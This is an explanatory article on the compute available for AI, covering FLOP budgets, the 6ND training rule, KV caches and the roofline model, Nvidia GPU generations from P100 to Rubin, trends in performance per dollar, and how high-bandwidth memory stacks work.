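# Chips, memory and the compute available for AI: GPUs, high-bandwidth memory, on-chip memory and MRAM

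## How chips and memory set a compute budget

Computers train and run AI systems by doing arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each such operation is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and FLOP/s is the number a chip can do per second. Chips for AI arithmetic are called accelerators. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google builds its own kind, the TPU. A developer's compute budget is the total number of operations it can run over some period, including training, experiments and serving users.

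The numbers that make up a model are stored in memory. If the memory delivers them more slowly than the chip can process them, the chip's arithmetic circuits sit idle part of the time. The compute a set of chips provides therefore depends on memory speed as well as arithmetic speed, and which of the two is the limit depends on the kind of AI work.

### From chips to operations

The budget follows from four quantities:

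compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time

Peak FLOP/s is the manufacturer's figure for the chip's maximum speed, and utilisation is the share of that peak that a real workload achieves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses this identity in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* to estimate compute totals that developers have not published.

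*EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an open language model of the same name, provides an example of the identity. The main phase of training took about 235,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, at an average utilisation of around 21%. Each A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying 235,000 hours by 3,600 seconds per hour, 312 trillion FLOP/s and 0.21 gives 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the report's total. The whole project took about 250,000 GPU-hours and €500,000. Utilisation reached 31% in the best stretches of the run, and the same training would have needed about a third fewer hours at that rate throughout.

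Utilisation varies considerably between projects. Meta reached 38–43% when it trained Llama 3.1 on Nvidia's H100, a range that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) adopts for its cost estimates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on the newer B300, or 18% including slow starts after interruptions. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models. Utilisation falls when chips wait on memory or on the network between them, and when work does not divide evenly among processors. Part of the gap arises because the advertised peak is hard to reach. An H100 can usually achieve only 80–85% of it, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

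The peak also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, lists one GPU of Nvidia's GB200 generation at 2,500 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, 5,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 10,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers (FP4). A utilisation figure can mislead if it doesn't state the format of the peak it uses. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes 8-bit training of the model DeepSeek-V3 at 368 trillion FLOP/s per H100. The utilisation of that run is 37% measured against the chip's 16-bit peak, or 19% measured against its 8-bit peak.

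Nvidia's headline speeds often assume sparsity, which means the chip can skip zeros that occur in a regular pattern. This doubles the listed speed, but ordinary (dense) training doesn't benefit from it. For example, Nvidia lists 360 PFLOP/s (one PFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) for a 72-GPU rack in 16-bit arithmetic. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that this is a sparse figure and the dense one is half as large.

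### How much arithmetic training takes

For a language model the total can also come from the other end, from the size of the model and of its training data. A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 16.2 billion words that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used as data came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The model itself is a very long list of numbers, its parameters or weights, which training adjusts little by little until the model predicts the next token well. Kaplan and colleagues gave the rule of thumb that is still in use:

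training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

The 6 comes from counting the operations on one weight for one token. In the forward pass, which turns the input into a prediction, the chip multiplies the weight by a number derived from the token and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. In training, a backward pass then works out how to change each weight to reduce the prediction error. Each layer must compute the slope of the error with respect to its weights, to update them, and the slope with respect to its inputs, to continue the calculation in the layer before. If a layer computes C = AB, where A is the inputs, B is the weights and L is the error, these slopes are Aᵀ(∂L/∂C) and (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows that each is a matrix multiplication that takes as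 many FLOP as the forward one. The backward pass therefore takes 4 FLOP per weight per token, and the two passes together take 6.

The rule leaves out some work, chiefly attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. For a typical design, the textbook gives the ratio of attention to the arithmetic the rule counts as T/(8W), where T is the number of tokens in the text and W is the model's width (how many numbers represent one token inside it). With a width of 8,192, attention adds an eighth at 8,192 tokens and equals the rest at around 64,000. The rule is still accurate in practice. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model, compared the rule's estimate with a full count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate.

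Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the size of Meta's larger Llama 3, takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The budget identity then gives a training time of about 18 days on ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation.

### Where the numbers sit

No single kind of memory is large, fast and cheap, so AI systems combine several. The table's H100 rows come from ZeroEntropy's *GPU Memory Hierarchy*, and the rest come from the rough comparison in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). Bandwidth is the number of bytes moved per second between the memory and the calculating circuits.

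| Memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Contents without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | On-chip memory of one H100 | about 50 MB, plus 228 KB per core | about 20 TB/s | lost |
| HBM | All the HBM of one H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | lost |
| Ordinary DRAM | One DDR5 module | 64 GB | 0.05 TB/s | lost |
| Flash | One flash card | 4,096 GB | 0.004 TB/s (reading) | kept |

SRAM sits on the same die as the calculating circuits. It is very fast, but each bit takes up a lot of the chip's area. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200*, a set of measurements on the H100's successor, found 256 KB of fast memory in each core, the same as in the H100. DRAM is the dense main memory of ordinary computers. A DRAM cell holds its bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so it needs constant refreshing as well as power. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked vertically right beside the accelerator,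 and a very wide connection makes it fast. Flash is non-volatile, meaning it keeps its contents with the power off, but a read from a flash card takes tens of microseconds, against 10 to 100 nanoseconds for DRAM. Flash cells also wear out after a limited number of writes.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that work closely together, shows how much the connection matters. By Nvidia's specifications, the rack has 13.4 TB of HBM with a combined bandwidth of 576 TB/s. Its general-purpose processors have another 17 TB of low-power DRAM, but with a bandwidth of 14 TB/s, about a fortieth of the HBM's.

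Moving data farther also takes more energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives a figure of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for one 64-bit read from off-chip DRAM, compared with a few picojoules for an on-chip floating-point operation. These figures are for an old manufacturing process of about 45 nanometres, so only their order of magnitude is reliable.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

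Running a trained model, called inference, needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token. Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the user's input in parallel. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

During prefill, the chip can fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of input tokens, but during decode for a single user, it has to fetch the weight again for each token. A GPU can't avoid this by keeping all the weights in on-chip memory, because a model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up 500 GB, ten thousand times the 50 MB in the table.

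Decode also involves a second kind of data. For every token it has processed, the model keeps two sets of intermediate results, the keys and the values, which attention uses to find and combine relevant earlier text. Storing them saves recomputing them at every step. This store is the KV cache, and its size in bytes is

2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys and values, and the heads are parallel copies of the attention step. The cache grows with every token, and the chip has to reread it for each new one. Patel and Singh calculate that for Llama 2 7B, with 13.4 GB of weights, the cache takes 2.1 GB at 4,000 tokens and would take 68.7 GB at 128,000. Newer designs share keys and values between heads. Llama 3 8B gets by with a quarter of that cache at the same length, which at 128,000 tokens is still slightly more than its weights.

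### The roofline model

Whether arithmetic or memory sets the limit is a matter of simple division. Suppose a piece of work consists of F operations and moves M bytes, on a chip with peak speed P and memory bandwidth B. The arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and the data movement at least M/B seconds. A chip can usually do both at once, fetching the next weights while it works on the current ones, so the total time is roughly the longer of the two. (With no overlap it would be their sum, which is at most twice as long.) Dividing the operations by the time gives

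attainable FLOP/s = F / max(F/P, M/B) = min(P, I × B)

where I = F/M is the arithmetic intensity, the operations the work performs per byte it moves.

This is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson put forward in *Roofline* in 2008. It is named for the shape of its graph, where attainable speed rises with intensity along a slope set by the bandwidth until it reaches a flat roof at the chip's peak. Faster arithmetic doesn't help work under the slope, which is memory-bound, and faster memory doesn't help work under the flat part, which is compute-bound. The two parts meet at an intensity of P/B, the minimum a workload needs to use the chip fully.

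Williams and colleagues had already seen that corner move to a higher intensity. AMD's four-core Opteron had slightly more than four times the peak speed of the two-core version but the same memory bandwidth, so the corner rose from about 1 FLOP per byte to 4.4. A program that did 1 FLOP per byte ran no faster on the new chip. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, the corner is at nearly 300 FLOPs per byte.

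### One rack as an example

The GB200 NVL72 rack has a dense FP4 peak of 720 PFLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 576 TB/s. To reach that peak, a workload must therefore perform at least 1,250 FLOP for each byte it moves to or from memory.

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. With 4-bit weights, each weight is half a byte and takes part in 2 FLOP per token, so decode for one user has an intensity of 4 FLOP per byte. At the rack's memory bandwidth of 576 trillion bytes per second, the roofline limit is 4 × 576 trillion, or 2.3 PFLOP/s, which is about 0.3% of the peak. If the model has a trillion weights, the rack takes 0.87 milliseconds to read 500 GB for each token and less than 3 microseconds to do the arithmetic.

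Batching raises the intensity by producing the next token for many users in the same step. The rack reads each weight once and applies it once per user, so the intensity is 4 FLOP per byte times the number of users. At about 310 users it reaches 1,250, and arithmetic becomes the limit. Adding users barely slows the step before that point, but does slow it afterward. Prefill passes 1,250 with a single user, because 8,000 input tokens share one reading of the weights just as 8,000 users would, for an intensity of 32,000.

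Using a smaller number format for both storage and arithmetic barely changes this threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic, the rack's dense peak is a quarter of its 4-bit peak, but each weight takes four times as many bytes, so the threshold is still about 310 users. The smaller format does make each step faster, because there are fewer bytes to read. Storing the weights in 4 bits but calculating in 16 lowers the threshold to about 80 users, though it limits the rack to the lower 16-bit peak.

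Real racks fall short of both peaks, especially peak bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of this kind to 111 test runs and found that the hardware achieved about 65% of its peak arithmetic but only 30% of its peak bandwidth. With those figures, the threshold would be nearer 680 users. This estimate is rough because the 30% also reflects the time GPUs spend passing data to each other.

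The larger omission is the KV cache. Users share the weights, but each has a separate cache, so batching does not reduce the amount of cache read per user. For a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, Patel and Singh's figures give a 16-bit cache of 1.3 GB for each user with 4,000 tokens of text. Each additional user adds about 150 billion operations and 1.3 GB of reading per token, so the intensity can never exceed about 110 FLOP per byte, however many users join. In FP4, this rack would therefore stay memory-bound in decode at any batch size. The figure of 310 users is best read as the point below which reading the weights alone takes longer than the arithmetic.

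### Models that use only some of their weights

Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. Parts of each layer exist in many alternative versions, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-235B, the running example in *LatentMoE* (2026), uses 8 of 128 experts per token. Kimi K2.6, the model in Epoch AI's study, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token.

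This mostly helps in training. The 6ND rule still works when N is the number of active parameters, which is how the *Beam Model Technical Report* applies it, so training Kimi K2.6 takes roughly as much arithmetic per token as training a 32-billion-parameter model.

Serving many users is less favourable, because their tokens go to different experts. For a single user, the rack reads only the experts that the token needs, so the intensity is still 4 FLOP per byte, as with a small dense model. If each token picked 8 of 128 experts at random, 16 users would together use about 64% of the experts in a layer, and 64 users about 98%. Beyond that, the rack reads practically all 500 GB of Kimi K2.6's weights at every step, while each token needs only 32/1,000 of the arithmetic that a dense model of that size would. The threshold of about 310 users therefore grows by the inverse of that fraction, to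 nearly 10,000. By Epoch AI's figures, each user would also need a cache of about 280 MB for an 8,000-token input, so the rack would be spending more time reading caches than weights well before arithmetic became the limit.

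## Nvidia's data-centre GPUs: where the growth in computing power came from

Each GB200 GPU in that rack can perform about 130 times as many 16-bit operations per second as the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. The P100 was Nvidia's first data-centre GPU with circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, and its first with HBM. The table runs from the P100 to Rubin, the 2026 generation, and gives peak dense speeds in trillions of operations per second.

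| GPU | Launch | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Transistors (billions) | Rated power | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 18.7 | – | – | 15.3 | 250 W | $7,700 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | – | – | 21.1 | 300 W | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 624 | – | 54.2 | 400 W | $13,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 1,980 | – | 80 | 700 W | $26,000–30,000 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 208 | 1,200 W | $37,000 |
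| GB300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 208 | 1,400 W | $42,000 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 336 | 1,800–2,300 W | – |

Nvidia rarely publishes prices. The H100 range is Epoch AI's estimate of what buyers paid between 2023 and 2025. The other prices are calculated from Epoch AI's data on performance per dollar and are in 2025 dollars. The A100's 8-bit figure is for whole-number arithmetic, because Nvidia introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic only with the H100.

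### How tensor cores multiply matrices

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. To get one entry of the result, a chip takes a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. Each step is a multiply-add, or 2 FLOP. Each arithmetic unit in the P100 did one or two multiply-adds at a time, and for each one it had to read two numbers and a running sum from nearby storage, then write the new sum back.

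The V100 introduced tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply two small matrices in one operation. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as multiplying two 4×4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adding a third matrix to the product. The result has 16 entries and each takes 4 multiply-adds, so the tensor core did 64 multiply-adds per clock cycle. Software cuts larger matrices into small tiles. Each tile of the result is the sum of several products of tiles, and the third matrix holds the running total.

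A tensor core uses each number several times after reading it. It reads 48 numbers (three matrices of 16) for its 64 multiply-adds, while 64 separate multiply-adds would need 192 reads. Larger tiles reuse each number more, because multiplying two n×n tiles takes n³ multiply-adds but only 3n² numbers. The chip can then devote more of its area and power to arithmetic and less to moving data and handling instructions.

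The V100 had 640 tensor cores. The GB300 also has 640, by Nvidia's count, but each one does 1,024 16-bit multiply-adds per cycle, 16 times as many as a V100 core. Its clock is also about a quarter faster, so its peak 16-bit throughput is 20 times the V100's.

### Shorter formats and the bit-operations measure

A floating-point number has a sign bit, some bits for its rough size (the exponent) and some bits for its digits. FP16 uses 1, 5 and 10 bits for these. FP4 uses 1, 2 and 1, which allows 15 different values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Such a coarse scale works because each small block of numbers gets its own multiplier. In Nvidia's version, NVFP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit multiplier, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average.

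Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) compared the speeds of AI chips in different number formats with their speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. On average, tensor cores were about 5 times as fast with a 19-bit format, 8 times with 16-bit numbers, 13 times with 8-bit whole numbers and 18 times with 4-bit whole numbers. By these averages, much of the speedup came from the tensor cores themselves, and each halving of the bits somewhat less than doubled the speed. However, the averages cover different sets of chips, and on the H100 going from 16 to 8 bits did double the speed.

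An old chip's 16-bit speed is hard to compare with a new chip's 4-bit speed. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each format's operations per second by its number of bits, and uses the highest result. US export rules for AI chips use the same measure under the name Total Processing Performance. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 990 × 16, or about 15,800 trillion bit-operations per second. Its 8-bit speed gives the same score because halving the bits doubles the speed.

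This no longer holds on Nvidia's newest chips. Rubin scores 140,000 trillion at 4 or 8 bits but only 64,000 trillion at 16, so a developer who still trains in 16-bit arithmetic would get less than half of what the official score suggests.

### Splitting the growth from the P100 to the GB300

The P100 scores 18.7 × 16, or about 300 trillion bit-operations per second, and the GB300 scores 15,000 × 4, or 60,000 trillion. That is the 200-fold increase that Epoch AI reports, for about 5.5 times the price after inflation. In plain operations per second, each chip in its shortest format, the increase is 800-fold. It splits up roughly as follows:

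| Source of growth | Factor |
|---|---|
| More silicon per package | 2.8 |
| More transistors per area | 4.8 |
| Faster clock | 1.5 |
| More 16-bit arithmetic per transistor, mainly from tensor cores | 6.7 |
| Additional 4-bit circuits | 1.5 |
| **Growth in bit-operations per second** | **about 200** |
| Numbers of 4 bits in place of 16 | 4 |
| **Growth in operations per second** | **about 800** |

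The GB300 has 208 billion transistors, 13.6 times as many as the P100's 15.3 billion. The P100 is a single die of 610 mm², according to Nvidia's specifications. The GB300 has two dies, each close to the largest area that a chipmaking machine can print at once, about 860 mm². If both dies were that size, the GB300 would have 2.8 times the silicon area and about 4.8 times as many transistors per mm². If they are a little smaller, density accounts for slightly more of the increase.

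The clock speed rose from about 1.3 GHz to 1.9 GHz. Together with the added transistors, this accounts for a factor of 20, but 16-bit speed rose 134-fold. The remaining factor of 6.7 came from doing more arithmetic per transistor in each clock cycle. Most of this gain came with one chip, the V100, which had 1.4 times the P100's transistors but 6.7 times its 16-bit speed. Some of it came by sacrificing performance in other uses. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia has cut back 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI does not. AMD's best GPU of 2025 is about 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic.

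By contrast, the later step from the H100 to the GB200 brought no gain in 16-bit speed per transistor. The transistor count rose 2.6-fold, mostly because the GB200 has two dies, and 16-bit speed rose 2.5-fold. Wccftech lists versions of the same manufacturing process for both. The GB300 then raised 4-bit speed by 50% with the same number of transistors, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* notes that this reduced speed in other formats, including 8-bit whole numbers.

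The extra circuits and the faster clock use more power, so higher power isn't a further factor to multiply by. The GB300's rated power is 5.6 times the P100's, so its performance per watt is about 36 times as high in bit-operations. Dividing rated power by peak speed gives 13 picojoules for a 16-bit operation on the P100. On the GB300, it gives 0.56 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 0.09 for a 4-bit one. These figures are idealised, since real chips don't run at exactly their rated power or peak speed.

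### Rubin's gains depend on the format

Nvidia began shipping Rubin in 2026 and expected to sell $20 billion of Rubin systems in one quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Rubin's dense 4-bit and 8-bit speeds are 3.5 times those of the GB200. *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis report by Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), attributes this to three changes. The chip has 224 cores (which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors) compared with the GB200's 160, the clock is 25% faster, and the tensor cores in each core do twice as many 4-bit and 8-bit multiply-adds per cycle. These factors of 1.4, 1.25 and 2 multiply to 3.5.

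Nvidia did not widen the circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit speed rose only 1.6-fold. The number of transistors also rose 1.6-fold, from 208 to 336 billion, so 16-bit speed per transistor stayed the same. Energy efficiency likewise improved at 4 bits but not at 16. At its maximum of 2,300 watts, Rubin's 16-bit peak is 1.7 trillion FLOP/s per watt, against 1.8 trillion for the GB300. At 4 bits, it is 15 trillion against 11 trillion. Users can lower the power limit to 1,800 watts, which Nvidia considers the most efficient setting. According to Chu and colleagues, raising it to 2,300 watts increases the whole rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less.

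Nvidia markets Rubin at 50 PFLOP/s per GPU, but its specification marks that figure as sparse and gives 35 PFLOP/s as the dense figure. Earlier GPUs could only skip zeros if the programmer had forced at least two of every four numbers to be zero, and few programmers did this because it made models less accurate. Rubin skips zeros that already occur in the data, and would have to avoid 30% of the work to get from 35 to 50 PFLOP/s. Chu and colleagues expect more people to use this version because it needs no effort from the programmer, but they report that many engineers doubt it will work well and say the 50 PFLOP/s figure may turn out to be "purely marketing".

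The shipped chip also has less memory bandwidth than Nvidia announced in January 2026, 19.2 TB/s instead of up to 22 TB/s. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) estimates that a Rubin rack will run most existing software 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a GB300 rack. This is a guess from the specifications, made before the racks shipped, but it seems reasonable for programs that don't yet use 4-bit arithmetic throughout.

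### Growth rates across 102 GPUs

A comparison of two chips can mislead if either is unusual. Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the company's first ones in the mid-2000s to those released in 2025, and found launch prices for 68 of them. For each quantity, they fitted one curve of constant percentage growth to all the GPUs and another to the best GPU of each year.

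| Quantity | All GPUs: growth per year (doubling time) | Best of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 62% (1.4 years) | 69% (1.3 years) |
| 32-bit FLOP/s | 51% (1.7 years) | 58% (1.5 years) |
| Launch price | 15% (5.0 years) | 23% (3.4 years) |
| Rated power | 5% (15 years) | 9% (8.5 years) |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 41% (2.0 years) | 38% (2.2 years) |
| 16-bit FLOP/s per watt | 55% (1.6 years) | 55% (1.6 years) |

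Memory bandwidth grew much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Rated power barely rose across the 102 GPUs as a whole, because a card that plugs into a standard expansion slot can normally receive at most about 300 watts, and 60 of the GPUs are rated between 200 and 300. The rated power of the best GPUs rose past that limit, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025.

These rates describe the past well, but the fitted curve spreads a large jump over the whole period, as if it were steady growth. GPUs from before 2016 had no 16-bit circuits, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used those GPUs' 32-bit speeds in the 16-bit series. By their account, 16-bit circuits and then tensor cores raised performance roughly tenfold within a few years.

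Earlier studies by Epoch AI avoided this by treating tensor cores and ordinary arithmetic as separate series, and covered a wider mix of about 170 devices. They found that 16-bit speed grew by 36% per year, and speed per dollar by 30%. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the two kinds of circuit compete for the same space on the chip, so it makes more sense to count them together. Counting them together is right for measuring how much faster Nvidia's chips have become, but separate series have an advantage for extrapolation, because Nvidia can only introduce tensor cores once.

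The choice of number format also affects the trend in energy efficiency. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that 32-bit FLOP/s per watt on AI chips doubled every 3 years, about half as fast as the 16-bit trend in the table.

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, gives the most optimistic estimate of growth. In Nvidia's 2024 version, AI computing power grew 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138% per year. This figure compares the P100's 19 trillion operations per second at 16 bits with the 20,000 trillion that a Blackwell chip (the generation of the GB200) reaches at 4 bits with sparsity. Dividing by 2 for sparsity and by 4 for the shorter format leaves about 130-fold growth, or 84% per year.

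### Performance per dollar

A developer with a fixed budget cares most about performance per dollar. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had grown 49% per year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. In 2022, Epoch AI had estimated a doubling every 2.46 years, or 33% per year, and called a doubling time under 2 years implausible given the data. Over five years, the newer rate gives a 7-fold gain and the older one a 4-fold gain.

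The two studies counted different things. The 2022 estimate used 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, most of which AI researchers did not typically use. It counted each model equally, regardless of sales. For the 26 models that appeared in AI research, the doubling time was 2.07 years, equivalent to growth of 40% per year. The choice of chips could therefore explain close to half of the gap, although with so few models the difference from the full set was not statistically significant.

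The 2022 estimate also used 32-bit speed, which has become a poor guide to AI performance. Nvidia lists 67 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic for the H100's generation and 80 trillion for the GB200's. Since a GB200 costs about 1.4 times as much as an H100 did in 2025, its performance per dollar would be 17% lower in 32-bit FLOP/s, although it is 76% higher in bit-operations. Epoch AI checked its 2022 result using 16-bit figures for 91 GPUs and got a similar doubling time of 2.3 years, but the uncertainty ranged from 1.7 to 3.6 years.

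The new estimate covers 24 AI chips and weights them by spending. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of all the chips sold by the total amount that buyers paid:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

A chip affects average performance per dollar only once people buy it in quantity. The average grew at 6% per year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and its close relatives. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the GB200 and GB300, which made up 79% of spending by the end of 2025.

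This correctly measures what the industry got for its money, but twelve quarters with a single change of GPU generation are not much to base a trend on. A study ending in mid-2024 would have found almost no growth. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66% reflects some of this uncertainty.

Over the longer period from the P100 to the GB300, performance per dollar rose 37-fold in nine years, also 49% per year. Counting only 16-bit speed, it rose 24-fold, or 43% per year, close to the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. For Nvidia's AI chips over the past decade, 40 to 50% per year is therefore a better estimate than the 2022 study's 33%. Prices are the weakest part of all these estimates. Large customers negotiate their own deals, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar results because they found no price for them.

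### Google's and Amazon's chips

In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 deliver much more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GPUs. Compared with an H100 at its 2025 price, Nvidia's GB300 delivers 2.3 times as much performance per dollar, Trainium2 4.4 times and the TPU v6e 5.9 times. In the last quarter of 2025, Trainium2 and the TPU v6e together accounted for about 5% of the spending in the data and 11% of the performance.

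However, the prices are not comparable. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's high profit margin. Google and Amazon design their own chips and did not sell them during the period of the data, so Epoch AI estimates what they pay their manufacturing partners. The TPU v6e would lose its advantage over the GB300 if Google sold it at 2.5 times that cost, and Trainium2 would lose its advantage if Amazon sold it at 1.9 times. The data therefore don't show that Google's chip is a better design than Nvidia's.

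They do show why it pays Google to make its own chips. Google's compute budget depends on what the chips cost Google itself, and on paper a dollar spent on TPUs buys 2.5 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on GB300s. The true advantage is smaller because the estimate leaves out what Google spends on designing the chips. Real workloads may also reach a different share of peak performance on each chip.

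### Below 4 bits

The move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers took two halvings and gave a factor of 4. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, so shorter formats can contribute at most another factor of 4. Even that is optimistic, because a 2-bit number has only four possible values and the shared multipliers don't shrink along with the numbers. With one 8-bit multiplier per 16 numbers, going from 4 bits to 2 reduces storage from 4.5 to 2.5 bits per number, a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.

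Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible, for physical and practical reasons, that number formats will keep getting shorter. Shorter formats are less accurate, and converting numbers to them takes extra work that often has to be tailored to the data. This is their judgement, and they did not test any format below 4 bits. Nvidia's decisions on Rubin are consistent with this view. The specification lists no format shorter than 4 bits, and the large gains came from adding more 4-bit and 8-bit circuits.

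Developers can still store weights in fewer than 4 bits and have the chip expand them before the calculation. This can speed up decode, but it doesn't raise the chip's peak speed, because a tensor core's circuits can only shrink if both numbers they multiply are short.

Adding 4-bit circuits at the expense of others has a limit too. Rubin's 4-bit speed is already almost nine times its 16-bit speed, so there isn't much 16-bit hardware left to convert. Once that runs out, growth per chip has to come from more transistors, faster clocks and better designs.

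The split from the P100 to the GB300 gives a rough idea of how much slower growth could be. More transistors and faster clocks alone increased computing power 20-fold in nine years, or 39% per year. After adjusting for the 5.5-fold increase in price, computing power per dollar grew only 15% per year. This is a pessimistic case because it assumes no further improvement in design and treats the whole price increase as unavoidable, when some of it may be profit that Nvidia could give up if competition forced it to.

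## High-bandwidth memory from 2013 to HBM4

Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is about nine times as fast as the H100's, but its memory bandwidth is only 5.7 times as high. That bandwidth comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Nvidia has used in its main data-centre GPUs since the P100. JEDEC, the body that sets standards for memory chips, adopted the first HBM standard in 2013 and published the fourth generation, HBM4, in April 2025. One HBM4 stack has 16 times the bandwidth of a first-generation stack.

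### How a stack works

HBM uses ordinary DRAM cells. Each cell has a capacitor that holds a charge and a transistor that connects the capacitor to a wire. The cells form a grid. To read a cell, the chip opens its whole row, senses the charges in it, picks out the columns it needs and closes the row. By Ma and Patterson's figures, a read takes about as long in HBM4 as in ordinary DRAM modules. HBM delivers more data per second because it reads from many places in parallel and has far more wires to carry the data.

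To build a stack, the manufacturer makes DRAM dies with thousands of copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias. It grinds down the back of each die until the die is thinner than a sheet of paper, then stacks the dies so that the vias line up. Tiny solder bumps join each die to the next. A base die at the bottom passes data between the vias and chips outside the stack.

An HBM stack has too many connections for an ordinary circuit board. In the first standard, each stack has eight channels, which are independent paths to separate parts of the memory. *Highlights of the High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard* (O'Connor, 2014) lists 193 connections per channel, 128 of which carry data. That makes more than 1,500 per stack, not counting those for power. The stack and the accelerator therefore sit side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon with very fine wiring.

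Because these wires are short and numerous, each one can run slowly and use little energy. O'Connor compared HBM with the best graphics card of 2014, which had 384 data wires running at 7 gigabits per second (Gb/s) to 12 memory chips, for 336 GB/s in total. A single HBM stack had 1,024 data wires running at 1 to 2 Gb/s, for 128 to 256 GB/s. HBM used 6 to 7 picojoules per bit, compared with 18 to 22 for the graphics card's memory. Ma and Patterson's rough figures for an HBM4 stack, 40 watts at 1,638 GB/s, imply about 3 picojoules per bit.

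### Bandwidth, height and the edge of the chip

The bandwidth of a stack is

bandwidth = data pins × rate per pin ÷ 8

where a data pin is one data connection and the 8 converts bits to bytes. For HBM4, 2,048 pins × 8 Gb/s ÷ 8 = 2,048 GB/s.

This formula does not include the number of dies, because all the dies in a stack share the same pins. Extra dies therefore add capacity but not bandwidth. According to Design & Reuse, JEDEC's 2018 update of the standard supports stacks of 2, 4, 8 or 12 dies, all at full bandwidth. For HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, Siemens (2026) lists 24 GB for a stack of 8 dies and 36 GB for a stack of 12, both with a bandwidth of about 1.2 TB/s. At that rate, reading the whole stack takes about 20 milliseconds with 8 dies and 30 milliseconds with 12.

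An accelerator can also get more bandwidth by connecting to more stacks, but each stack has to sit right next to the die, and the circuits that drive the connections take up space along the die's edge. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* describes a package of two accelerator dies, each with two stacks on each of its long edges, for eight stacks in all. The dies also need edge space for the link between them and for connections to other chips.

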